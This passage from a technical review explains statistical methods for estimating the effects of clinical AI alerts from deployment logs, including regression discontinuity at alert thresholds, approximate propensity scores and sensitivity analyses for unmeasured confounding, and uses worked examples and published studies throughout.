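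Choosing a control group from the same workplace creates another difficulty. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a study of 396,466 messages that patients sent to nurses. An AI model flagged urgent messages so that nurses could read them first, instead of in order of arrival. The researchers compared the change in waiting time for high-scoring messages with the change for low-scoring messages, and estimated that the tool cut the typical wait by 9 minutes during business hours and 21 minutes outside them.

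The two groups of messages shared one queue, so moving some forward pushes others back. If urgent messages reached a nurse 5 minutes sooner and the others 4 minutes later, the estimated gain under this method would be 9 minutes. The new system also affected the low-scoring messages, so their waits don't show what would have happened without it. No weighting or outcome model can correct for this interference between cases.

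Comparing separate facilities avoids the problem of the shared queue, but their managers choose whether to adopt the AI. Kosmidis and colleagues compared 94 nursing homes that had added an AI feature to their electronic records with 124 that used the same records without it. Sixteen of 18 quality measures improved more in the homes with the AI feature. The two groups' earlier trends were similar enough to meet the study's own criterion for only 11 of these. A nursing home that buys such a feature may also be investing in better care in other ways.

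### The missing doubly robust study

Doubly robust methods are well established in health research, but no published study appears to have applied one, such as AIPW or targeted maximum likelihood estimation, to a log of medical AI recommendations. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation uses the propensity scores to adjust the outcome model's predictions before averaging them.

Kosmidis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this gap. They reviewed causal studies related to nursing published between January 2015 and June 2026 and found 15 that met their criteria. Ten evaluated a machine learning tool, five used machine learning to estimate an effect, and none did both. An evaluation of Kenyan HIV clinics that moved routine care from clinical officers to nurses used targeted maximum likelihood, and a trial of follow-up after hip and knee surgery used AIPW. The review covers only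 English-language research connected with nursing or midwifery, so it could have missed a study in radiology or pharmacy.

PRAIM comes closest to being an exception, since its weights serve the same purpose as a method designed for balancing. The study is informative more because of its data than its estimator. Radiologists made different choices about similar examinations, and the software saved its predictions for both groups. In the before-and-after studies, a second model would not correct for events that coincided with the launch.

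Eisemann and colleagues have released their code and anonymised data on individual women, so anyone can now extend the PRAIM analysis. An analyst could add an outcome model, include any finer-grained AI predictions in the dataset, and check whether the safety-net flag is balanced within reader sets. The study lists Vara, the company that sells the software, among its authors' affiliations, which is another reason for an independent team to do this work.

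## Natural experiments at alert thresholds

Most alerts follow a fixed threshold, so their logs lack the overlap that weighting requires. Regression discontinuity instead estimates an alert's effect by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. If an alert appears at a risk score of 65, a patient who scores 65.1 gets one and a patient who scores 64.9 does not, although the two are about equally ill.

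### The jump at the threshold

Write S for the score and c for the threshold. As Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain, the method assumes that neither the average outcome with an alert nor the average outcome without one changes abruptly at the threshold. Any jump in the actual outcomes at c is then the alert's effect on patients there:

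E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] = (average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c)

Suppose an alert appears at a score of 0.50. The risk of death without it is 0.4 times the score, and the alert lowers that risk by 0.04. If scores are evenly spread, the comparison depends on how close the patients are to the threshold:

| Comparison | Risk below | Risk above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within 0.10 of the threshold | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |
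| Scores within 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.162 | −0.036 |
| Lines fitted on each side and extended to 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.160 | −0.040 |

Analysts therefore fit a separate line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. The range of scores they use is the bandwidth. A wider bandwidth includes more patients but relies more on the data following straight lines.

Some thresholds change only the probability of a treatment. In an example used by Cattaneo and Titiunik, Goulden and colleagues studied 156,028 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lungs to find out whether CT scans with contrast dye harmed the kidneys. Guidelines recommended the scan if a blood marker was above a cutoff, usually 500 ng/mL. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older on average than those below it, but the age gap was much smaller near the cutoff.

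Crossing the cutoff changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Since many patients' care did not follow the cutoff, the researchers divided this change by the increase in the probability of a scan, which was about 0.25 according to the published figures. The result, −0.4, is the estimated effect of the scan on patients who had it because they crossed the cutoff. Its interval, −4.9 to 4.0, is about four times as wide. This version, called fuzzy regression discontinuity, would suit an alert like COMPOSER's because that alert appears only if a nurse opens the chart.

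### Why the logged score is enough

Suppose the score depends partly on a nurse's note that is missing from the log. Some patients reach 0.50 because of the note and others because of their laboratory results. The mix may differ greatly between 0.30 and 0.70, but it should be nearly the same at 0.499 and 0.501. The note therefore cannot explain a jump in deaths at 0.50.

The analyst needs to know the threshold and have a log of the score, the outcome and, for the fuzzy version, whether the alert appeared. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that recording past risk scores can require extra data collection. Recorded covariates such as age or earlier illness are useful for checking the method, since they should not jump at the threshold.

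The assumption can still fail. A nurse who wants to avoid an alert might re-measure a borderline heart rate, or the hospital might use the same score to decide which patients get a bed with closer monitoring. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checks that can expose such problems but can't rule them out: whether the number of patients jumps at the threshold, whether apparent effects occur at fake thresholds, and whether the result depends on the bandwidth or on the few patients closest to the threshold.

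The main weakness is that the estimate applies only to patients with scores near the threshold. The value of a deployed rule also depends on patients with scores far above it, for whom the alert may add little because staff are already at the bedside. The estimate is better suited to deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, because a small move would change alerts only for patients near it.

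### Averaging the algorithm's output around each case

Some algorithms do not compare a single score with a threshold. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the idea to any algorithm that the analyst can run, including one with many inputs and an irregular boundary between its recommendations. Their method has four steps:

1. Rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that distances in age and in lactate are comparable.
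2. Around each case, draw many random points from a ball of small radius δ. Run the algorithm on every point and average the resulting probabilities of a recommendation. This average is the approximate propensity score, p.
3. Keep only the cases where p is strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Estimate the effect of the human decision D, using the recommendation A as an instrument and adjusting for p.

Suppose an algorithm recommends treatment when heart rate is at least 1 standard deviation above average, and δ is 0.1. For a patient at 1.04, the ball runs from 0.94 to 1.14, and 70% of it is above the threshold, so p is 0.7. For a patient at 1.20, the whole ball is above the threshold, so p is 1 and the patient is excluded from the analysis. With one input, p is a rescaled distance from the threshold, and the method becomes a regression discontinuity with the same slope on both sides. With several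 inputs, p is 0.5 on a smooth boundary and 0.25 at a corner where two inputs must both exceed their thresholds.

An instrument is something that changes a decision but affects the outcome only through that decision. The fourth step uses two regressions:

D = γ₀ + γ₁A + γ₂p + error

Y = β₀ + β₁D̂ + β₂p + error

The first regression predicts the decision, and the second relates the outcome to the predicted decision, D̂. If the algorithm is deterministic, β₁ converges to an average effect for cases at the boundary whose decision depends on the recommendation. An alert that makes nurses watch a patient more closely would violate the instrument's condition if D records only whether the patient received antibiotics. An analyst who wants the effect of the recommendation itself can avoid this problem by regressing Y directly on A and p.

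Narita and Yata tested the method on simulated data with 100 inputs and 10,000 cases. The algorithm assigned about 1% of the cases at random and the rest by a fixed rule. Adding cases near the boundary to the randomised ones lowered the overall error at several values of δ. A larger δ reduced the random variation but increased the bias.

### Relief funding for hospitals

Narita and Yata applied the method to $10 billion of US pandemic relief for hospitals. The allocation rule was a published formula, not an AI system. A hospital was eligible if it met three conditions:

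- Its index of low-income patients was at least 20.2%.
- Its unpaid care cost at least $25,000 per bed.
- Its profit margin was at most 3%.

Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. The question was whether the money allowed hospitals to treat more patients with COVID-19:

| Method | Change in COVID-19 inpatients per extra $1 million |
|---|---|
| Plain regression on funding | +5.58 |
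| Eligibility as an instrument, without adjustment | +3.25 |
| Eligibility as an instrument, adjusted for p | −1.03 to −4.08 |

The adjusted estimates were not statistically significant, and Narita and Yata conclude that the funding had little or no effect. They found no substantial effect in the following months either. *Algorithm as Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2024), a later version, reports the same conclusion.

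An ordinary regression that adjusted for all three eligibility measures also gave a significant positive result. The log held every input, but the linear adjustment had to compare hospitals with no close counterparts. After adjusting for p with a small δ, Narita and Yata found that eligible and ineligible hospitals had similar finances and patient numbers, which supports their comparison. No experiment confirms it, however, and the naive and adjusted estimates may differ partly because the naive ones cover all hospitals while the adjusted ones cover only those near the boundary.

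### A missing input breaks one method but not the other

The hospital rule used three public inputs, so Narita and Yata could recompute every hospital's eligibility. An analyst with an AI system's log may lack both the complete inputs and a working copy of the model.

Suppose an alert appears when a laboratory component and a note component total at least 0.50. A patient with 0.30 from the laboratory and 0.21 from the note scores 0.51, just above the threshold. If the log lacks the note and the analyst substitutes a typical value of 0.10, the patient appears to score 0.40, and the analysis excludes that patient. Another patient with 0.42 from the laboratory and 0.40 from the note scores 0.82 but appears to score 0.52, so the analysis treats that patient as borderline. Among the patients who look borderline, those with alerts will tend to have more worrying notes, which is the same confounding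 as before.

If the log contains the total score, the analyst can see that the first patient scored 0.51 and the second 0.82, and can then use ordinary regression discontinuity without the note.

A logged score can also be less useful than the inputs. Narita and Yata give the example of a simple decision tree that produces only three different scores. No patient's score is close to the threshold, so we can't compare patients just above it with patients just below it. If the tree's inputs are continuous and the log contains them, the approximate propensity score can still identify patients who nearly fell into another branch.

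Inputs matter again when a hospital updates its model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the analyst calculates the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold. If only the threshold changed, the logged scores and the list of thresholds are enough. If the model changed, the analyst has to run the new model on earlier patients' inputs. In simulations of 3,000 patients, the method had lower bias and error than both inverse-probability weighting and its augmented version. In one run with a changing threshold, the estimate was 0.240 and the true effect was 0.247. In another, where the model changed, the estimate was 0.132 and the true effect was 0.090.

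A hospital without the inputs could analyse each version's log separately, but fewer patients would be near each threshold.

### A deterioration alert at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied regression discontinuity to an alert used at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and the physician, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps.

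The study covered 9,938 patients on four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. Each patient had many scores, so Gallo and colleagues used the highest one before any deterioration event as the running variable, the quantity they compared with the threshold. The outcome was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The main estimate came from the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, and it did not require the 31 inputs.

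At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of such an event by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated reduction in in-hospital deaths was 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase, so the study gives little evidence on whether the alert saves lives. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after a rollout involving the same index, but that is a before-and-after comparison.

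The choice of bandwidth affects the main result. An automatic procedure selected a bandwidth of 6.09 points, which gave a reduction of 11.9 points. Gallo and colleagues thought an outlier had distorted this choice and used 7 instead. The estimates favoured the alert at every bandwidth they tried, from 1 to 15 points, but the confidence intervals included zero at bandwidths above 9.

Other checks were reassuring. The number of patients, their ages and their earlier illnesses did not jump at the threshold. In a placebo analysis of patients whose scores the system calculated silently, the estimated effect was an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1.

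The result estimates the alert's effect on patients at the threshold, not the value of the whole alert system. About 8% of the patients reached a score of 65. If the alert helped all of them as much as it helped those at the threshold, it would prevent about 8 events per 1,000 admissions. But more than half of them scored over 72, beyond the range that the main analysis used. If the alert did nothing for those patients, it would prevent about 4 events per 1,000 admissions.

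Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reports that a letter by Goulden and a reply from Gallo and two colleagues discussed the bandwidth and the time between a patient's first score above the threshold and their highest score. The timing matters because the highest score can come after an alert has changed the patient's care. Gallo and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility in the original article. They found little or no delay between the first score above 65 and the highest score among patients near the threshold, and they expected that if later scores were lowered, the alert would look less effective than it was.

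### When an alert changes later scores

Hait works out how the highest score affects the estimate in general. Hait uses the Stanford study only as motivation and does not reassess its data or result.

In Hait's model, each patient has two independent scores, both spread evenly across the scale. An alert appears if either score reaches the threshold, which is in the middle of the scale. Without an alert, the risk of a bad outcome rises with the second score, from 0.20 at the bottom of the scale to 0.60 at the top. Each alert lowers the risk by 0.04.

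Patients whose highest score is just below the threshold never had an alert. Half of them had their highest score first and a lower one afterwards, and their average risk is 0.30. The other half had their highest score at the second measurement, when their risk was 0.40. The group's average risk is therefore 0.35.

Now suppose that an alert after the first score lowers the second by half the length of the scale. A first score just above the threshold then remains the patient's highest, even if the second would otherwise have been near the top. The group just above the threshold therefore includes patients who were going to become much sicker. The group's average risk would be 0.40 without an alert, and the alert lowers it to 0.36. Because the average risk just below the threshold is 0.35, the alert appears to increase risk by one percentage point when it actually reduces it by four.

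The result depends on how later scores respond:

| Effect of an early alert on the later score | Estimated effect, in percentage points (true effect −4) |
|---|---|
| None | −4.0 |
| Falls by a quarter of the scale | −2.0 |
| Falls by half of the scale | +1.0 |
| Rises by an eighth of the scale | −4.4 |
| Falls by half for some patients and rises by half for as many others | +1.0 |

The bias can therefore exaggerate a benefit as well as hide one. Reversing the sign in this model takes a very large response, 50 points on a 100-point scale, and Hait has not shown that any clinical system behaves this way. But later scores probably respond somewhat, because successful treatment lowers a score, while the extra tests and closer monitoring that follow an alert can raise it.

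If alerts move later scores in only one direction, any bias comes with a jump in the number of patients at the threshold. Hait shows that the bias equals the relative size of that jump multiplied by the difference in risk between the patients whom the alert moved into or out of the group just above the threshold and the patients just below it. When scores fall by a quarter of the scale, the bias is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or two percentage points. The size of the jump therefore limits the possible bias, but a study can fail to detect a jump that exists. If some scores rise and others fall, as in the table's last row, the movements can cancel out in the patient count while the bias remains.

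Other common checks can miss the problem too. A placebo test that uses silent scores cannot detect feedback, because silent scores cannot change anyone's care. A short delay between the first score above the threshold and the highest score does not rule out feedback either. In Hait's model, almost every patient just above the threshold has no delay, with or without feedback.

Better statistical methods do not help, because they do not remove the difference between the two groups. In simulations with the opposing movements, narrowing the bandwidth increased the random variation but left the average estimate almost unchanged. Adjusting for covariates with machine learning made the estimates about four times as precise, but only 30% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, compared with 89% when there was no feedback.

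### Using the first score instead

The first score comes before any alert, so no alert can have changed it. Hait's alternative is to compare patients whose first scores were just above and just below the threshold. Everyone above it gets an alert immediately, but some patients below it get one later, so the comparison needs the fuzzy version of the method. In the model, half of the patients below the threshold eventually get an alert, so crossing it raises the probability of an alert by 0.5. Crossing it also lowers the risk by 0.02, and dividing −0.02 by 0.5 gives the correct effect of −0.04.

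This works only if an early alert has the same effect as a late one, and if which side of the threshold the first score falls on affects the outcome only through alerts. The first condition is doubtful for a deterioration alert, which is meant to bring help sooner. If early alerts work better, the estimate mixes the effect of getting an alert with the effect of getting it early.

The method also needs every score and its time, and it is less precise. In Hait's tests with 6,000 patients, its standard error was about twice that of the highest-score analysis. Most patients on a general ward are probably stable when they arrive, so few first scores would be close to the threshold.

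Hait recommends reporting both analyses where the data allow it. A large difference between them may come from feedback, from the timing of alerts, or from the two methods covering different patients. Agreement between them does not rule out feedback, because the bias from feedback can be small.

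## How far missing inputs could move an estimate

If a log lacks both the AI's score and the probability of each alert, an analyst cannot remove the confounding, but can use a sensitivity analysis to find out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Cornfield and colleagues did the first formal sensitivity analysis in 1959, in response to the suggestion that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer. As Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, the predisposition would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link. That seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

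### A limit on the odds of an alert

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how much missing factors could change a patient's odds of an alert. The odds are the probability of an alert divided by the probability of none, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. As before, π is the true alert probability given X and U, and e is the propensity score. The model assumes that for every patient

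1/Λ ≤ [π/(1 − π)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, the missing factors don't affect who gets an alert, and if Λ is 2, they can at most double or halve the odds of getting one.

To see what this implies for deaths, take patients with the same recorded covariates. Let r be the death rate among those without an alert, which the log contains, and q the rate at which the alerted patients would have died without one, which it does not. By Bayes' rule, q/r equals the odds of an alert among patients who would die without one, divided by the odds among all patients with those covariates. Patients who would die without an alert are a mixture of patients with different values of U, so their odds cannot be more extreme than the most extreme odds for any single value. Therefore q is at least r/Λ and at most Λr. The same argument applies to survival, so 1 − q lies between (1 − r)/Λ and Λ(1 − r). Together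 these give

max{ r/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − r) } ≤ q ≤ min{ Λr, 1 − (1 − r)/Λ }

The same limits apply to the death rate that unalerted patients would have had with an alert, except that r is now the death rate among alerted patients.

In the invented hospital without the nurse's note, half of the patients had an alert, and the death rates were 0.21 with an alert and 0.14 without. At Λ = 1.5, the alerted patients could have had a risk of up to 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.21 without their alerts, and the unalerted patients a risk as low as 0.21/1.5 = 0.14 with one. In that case the alert does nothing, and the whole difference comes from how sick the patients were. Other values of Λ give these ranges:

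| Λ | Average effect of an alert | Effect of the deployed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0 to +0.15 | 0 to +0.06 |
| 1.97 | −0.05 to +0.21 | −0.03 to +0.07 |
| 4 | −0.22 to +0.42 | −0.18 to +0.09 |
| No limit | −0.47 to +0.54 | −0.40 to +0.11 |

The range first includes the true effect, −0.05, at about Λ = 1.97. The note's actual strength is 4, because it changes the odds of an alert from 1 to either 4 or ¼. An analyst who somehow knew this would get a range that includes the true effect, but also the possibility that alerts kill two patients in five. The calculation does not make values in the middle of the range more likely than those at the ends.

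These figures treat each visit as a single decision. If the missing factors can influence every hourly alert, the uncertainty compounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and to a trial of treatments for autistic children. Some comparisons between treatment rules held up at limits above 5 when only one decision was confounded, but the bounds became uninformative near 1.5 when every decision was.

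### When the AI follows a fixed rule

If the AI is deterministic and nothing else affects the alert, the odds of an alert are zero or infinite for every patient. No finite Λ then satisfies the model, even if the missing input is only weakly related to survival.

Zhao and colleagues, following a suggestion by Robins, solve this by stating the limit in terms of potential outcomes instead of the input. They replace π with the probability of an alert given X and a potential outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) writes the same model as a ratio of outcome distributions, like the q/r above. In the deterministic version of the hospital, the alerted patients would have died at a rate of 0.30 without alerts, and the unalerted patients died at a rate of 0.10, so Λ has to be at least 3 for the no-alert outcome. The deployed rule looks harmful in the log, with an estimated effect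 of +0.075. The range for the rule's effect reaches zero at Λ = 2.5 and the true effect of −0.025 at Λ = 3.

This version also gives a narrower range when the AI acts partly at random. The note multiplies the odds of an alert by 4, but it predicts deaths imperfectly, so the alerted patients' no-alert risk is only 0.26/0.14 = 1.86 times that of the unalerted patients. A limit of 1.86 is enough to cover the true effect of the deployed rule.

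Λ is also easier to discuss in this form. A clinician can't say how much a missing note changes the odds of an alert, but might have a view on whether flagged patients were twice as likely to die as unflagged patients with the same chart. However, that ratio is almost the quantity the analyst was trying to estimate, so choosing Λ this way comes close to choosing the most favourable answer one is willing to accept.

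### Bounds that tolerate a wrong model

Real logs have many covariates, so analysts need models to calculate the bounds. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, show how to do this in a way that restores some protection against wrong models. They call bounds sharp if they are the tightest that the data and Λ allow, and valid if they contain the sharp range, even if they are wider than necessary.

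For continuous outcomes, their estimator uses three models:

- a propensity model
- a model of a high or low quantile of the outcome, which determines the cutoff between "large" and "small" outcomes in the worst case
- a regression that predicts an outcome adjusted for the worst case

"Double sharpness" means that the estimated bounds converge to the sharp ones if the quantile model is right and either the propensity model or the regression is also right. "Double validity" means that even if the quantile model is wrong, the bounds are still valid in a large log if the propensity model is right or the regression correctly predicts the adjusted outcome it was given.

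For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the analyst needs only the two models that AIPW already uses. The bounds are valid if either model is right, and sharp if the outcome model is right. This is because the upper limit of q is the smaller of two expressions, and the analyst uses the outcome model to determine which one applies. If that model is wrong, the analyst may use the larger expression, which makes the bound too wide but never too narrow, while correct weights remove the model's other errors. In the hospital at Λ = 4, if the outcome model predicts a risk of 0.15 for alerted patients instead of 0.21 but the propensity scores are correct, the upper end of the effect's range becomes +0.44 instead of +0.42.

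This robustness applies to the ends of a range, not to a single number, and it requires a large enough Λ. At Λ = 1 the method reduces to ordinary AIPW, so in the hospital it gives +0.07 no matter how good the models are.

Dorn and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a right heart catheter, a tube that doctors pass into the heart to take measurements. The AIPW estimate was that the catheter reduced 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8). The range reached zero at Λ = 1.23, or at 1.12 after allowing for sampling error. The patients' records include many medical and demographic facts, and the result is statistically significant, yet an unrecorded factor that changed the odds of treatment by about an eighth could explain it.

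### Choosing a rule for the worst case

A hospital may care more about which patients should have alerts than about the size of an effect. Hess and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the average outcome under any proposed rule for assigning treatment, where lower outcomes are better, and choose the rule with the lowest bound. An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou had to search for the worst case numerically and used unstable weights. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case and add a correction for errors in the fitted models, as AIPW does. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples and works with more than two treatments.

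In their simulations, described earlier, the new method lost much less than ordinary doubly robust learning as the hidden confounder became stronger. The table shows how far each learned rule improved the average outcome over random assignment:

| Confounding strength | Ordinary doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
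| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Preparing for the worst case worsens results when confounding is weak, as the first row shows. At a confounding strength of 16, the new method's results also varied a lot between runs.

Both robust methods were given the true strength, which no hospital would know. Hess and colleagues therefore fixed the true strength at 7 and varied the assumed one from 1 to 100. Their method still clearly beat the ordinary one at 100, which is close to assuming nothing. The Kallus and Zhou method reverted to its baseline rule as the assumed strength grew, because it recommends a change only when the change helps in the worst case.

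Hess and colleagues also bound the difference between a new rule and an existing one. If even the worst case favours the new rule, the hospital can adopt it with confidence, provided the assumed strength of the missing inputs is high enough. But their formula subtracts the best case for the old rule from the worst case for the new one, even for patients whom both rules treat identically. These patients widen the bound without contributing any real difference, so a small change to an alert rule would rarely pass this test.

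### Limiting the average instead of the extreme

Λ has to cover the most extreme patient, so if a note makes an alert almost certain for one patient in a thousand, Λ must be very large even though the average effect barely changes. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) object in *Long Story Short* that bounding the most extreme case is a much stronger assumption than necessary. In a standard model with a normally distributed confounder, Λ is infinite no matter how weak the confounder is.

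Their alternative starts from the exact bias. It is a product of four terms:

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

S is calculated from the log. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing input explains. C_D² measures how much adding the missing input improves the prediction of treatment, as the proportional increase in the average of 1/[π(1 − π)]. ρ is the correlation between the error in the outcome model and the error in the weights. An input can affect both alerts and deaths and still cause no bias if these errors are uncorrelated.

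In the hospital, S is 0.757. The note explains 4.5% of the remaining variation in deaths, so C_Y is 0.211. It raises 1/[π(1 − π)] from 4 to 6.25, so C_D is 0.75. The product of S, C_Y and C_D is 0.12, so the range is 0.07 ± 0.12, or −0.05 to +0.19. One end is exactly the true effect because the two errors are perfectly correlated here. The range is less than half as wide as the one at Λ = 4 because the analyst has also limited how well the note predicts deaths. Without that limit, C_Y could be 1 and the range would be −0.50 to +0.64, wider than the range with no assumptions.

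The sensitivity check in the Windows study came from Chernozhukov and colleagues, who call its result a "robustness value". In the hospital, this value is about 9%, ignoring sampling error. A confounder that explains less than that share of the remaining variation in both alerts and deaths cannot reverse the result. The note explains far more than that share for alerts but less for deaths, so a reader who looked only at deaths might dismiss it even though it reverses the sign.

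Their main example asks whether access to a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, raises people's wealth. Adjusting for income and other covariates cut the estimate from $19,559 to about $9,000. The most plausible missing factor was the employer, since some employers match their workers' contributions. Matching is usually worth at most 5% of salary, so the researchers calculated that employers might explain 4% of the remaining variation in wealth, and they assumed 3% for access to the plan. The resulting bias could be up to about $4,200. After allowing for it, the lower confidence limit was still about $2,500. The argument is convincing because the figure for wealth comes from knowledge about employers, not from the dataset.

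An equivalent argument for an AI system would need someone to estimate how much a missing note could improve the prediction of deaths. Most clinicians do not think in shares of variation, and 4.5% sounds negligible. The formula also fails for a deterministic AI, because 1/[π(1 − π)] is infinite. Treating the potential outcomes as the missing input can avoid this problem, but they explain all of the remaining variation in the outcome, so C_Y returns to 1.

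Other methods relax the worst case. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) limits the average squared ratio of the two propensity scores, which can give tighter bounds. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (Cui and Li, 2025) applies Λ to most patients and allows unlimited confounding for the rest, including alert probabilities of 0 or 1. This would suit a hospital where a few notes trigger an alert automatically, but not one where a fixed rule decides every alert, since every patient would then be an exception. Cui and Li also estimate the effect with overlap weights, which give no weight to patients who were certain to have an alert, although the value of a deployed rule depends on those patients too.

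Another approach limits only the share of cases with confounding. Bonvini and Kennedy proposed this in *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019), and *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) develops a related method. This approach gives the ordinary estimate when the share is zero and the range with no assumptions when it is 100%. By its formula, confounding in 4% of cases is enough to remove the apparent harm of the hospital's alert rule. In the worst case, those 41 of the 1,000 patients all had alerts and would have died without them.

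### Recorded covariates as a yardstick

Few people have an intuition for Λ or C_Y, so analysts often compare the missing input with recorded ones. They remove one covariate at a time, see how much the result changes, and ask whether a missing input could change it more.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build this comparison into the model. In their simplest version, the bias from missing factors is at most Γ times the largest change caused by removing one recorded covariate. They applied it to 5,000 births in Pennsylvania, where smoking appeared to lower a baby's weight by 272 grams. Removing the parents' education changed this estimate by 47 grams, more than removing any other covariate did. The confidence interval reached zero at a Γ of about 3, which means the bias from missing factors would have to be about three times the change from removing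 education for the interval to include zero.

The yardstick is itself an estimate, with a confidence interval from 0 to 118 grams. Analysts usually ignore this uncertainty. In this example, ignoring it made the result look more robust than it was for values of Γ above 2. McClean and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can abuse the method by choosing the covariates that make Γ look large. Removing one covariate at a time can also understate each covariate's importance, since a similar one may take its place.

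A missing input may not resemble the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that benchmarks imply no limit on the real confounder without a strong assumption that it does. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) states that, for the marginal sensitivity model, the analyst has to assume that omitting the confounder causes the same worst-case error as omitting the recorded covariate. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that such comparisons cannot rule out confounding. In the Windows study, even a benchmark based on the strongest recorded covariate was far too small.

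AI logs give particular reason for doubt, because the inputs they are most likely to lack, such as free text and images, may be the most informative. In the hospital where the log holds only age, which is unrelated to alerts, removing age changes nothing. The yardstick is then zero, and the calibrated model implies no confounding at any value of Γ.

Comparisons between studies can also mislead, since Bonvini and Kennedy observe that a study with many recorded confounders can look more fragile than one with none. Each sensitivity parameter describes only what the recorded covariates miss, so a Λ of 1.2 may be larger than needed for a detailed log and far too small for a sparse one.

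### What a vendor could measure

Nobody can go back and find out how much a doctor's unrecorded intuition influenced each decision, but a vendor can run its AI model again. The following proposal is inferred from the formulas above and does not appear to have been tested on a deployed system.

If the vendor still has the notes for a sample of patients, it could run the model on each patient's other inputs combined with notes from many patients with similar records, and count how often the alert changes. This would show how widely π varies among patients who look alike in the log. The vendor could use that variation to calculate C_D or a value of Λ, and report the figures without releasing any notes. As with a logged propensity, figures from the software alone would not cover a nurse's choice to open the chart.

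In the hospital, the vendor would report a C_D of 0.75. The only remaining unknown would be how well the note predicts deaths among patients with the same records. The estimate of +0.07 would fall to zero if the note explained 1.5% of the remaining variation in deaths, and to −0.05 if it explained 4.5%.

The analyst cannot get that last number by rerunning the model, because a model can rely heavily on a pattern that does not hold in this hospital. The analyst has to link the notes to outcomes, preferably from a period when the system ran silently and no alert could have changed those outcomes. The analyst could then directly compare death rates between flagged and unflagged patients with the same recorded covariates, which gives Λ in its outcome form, even for a deterministic AI.

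A sensitivity analysis may be unnecessary if the vendor can rerun the model for every logged case. If the alerts were partly random, the analyst can then use the recovered alert probabilities as logged propensities and estimate the effect directly.

### Stand-ins for the missing input

Sometimes the log contains proxies for the missing input. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of intensive care, where clinicians react to a patient's appearance, and a record of other illnesses can serve as a rough proxy for frailty. Adjusting for a proxy leaves some of the bias, as adjusting for the hospital's triage code did. Proximal methods use two proxies to remove the remaining bias.

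Suppose the log contains that triage code, which matches the danger sign in 90% of patients, and also an ambulance code that matches it in 80%. Among the 500 patients without an alert, the expected numbers are:

| Ambulance code | Patients | Positive triage code | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 80 (50%) | 32 (20%) |
| Negative | 340 | 50 (14.7%) | 38 (11.2%) |

The share of patients with a positive triage code differs by 35.3 percentage points between the two rows, and the death rate differs by a quarter as much, 8.8 points. In the whole hospital, 50% of patients have a positive triage code, the same as in the first row. The estimated death rate with no alerts is therefore 20%, which is correct even though neither code is accurate.

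This works only under strict conditions. Among patients with the same danger sign, the two codes must be unrelated, which would not hold if one hurried nurse got both wrong. The ambulance code must have no other connection with deaths, and the triage code no other connection with the alert. Both must also be informative enough about the missing input. Two yes-or-no codes can stand in for one yes-or-no sign, but not for everything in a page of notes.

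A single proxy can still reveal a problem if it serves as a negative control, as the safety-net flag did when it was used as a placebo outcome in the mammography study. Using a difference in the negative control to correct the estimate requires a further assumption about how the missing input's effect on the control compares with its effect on the real outcome.

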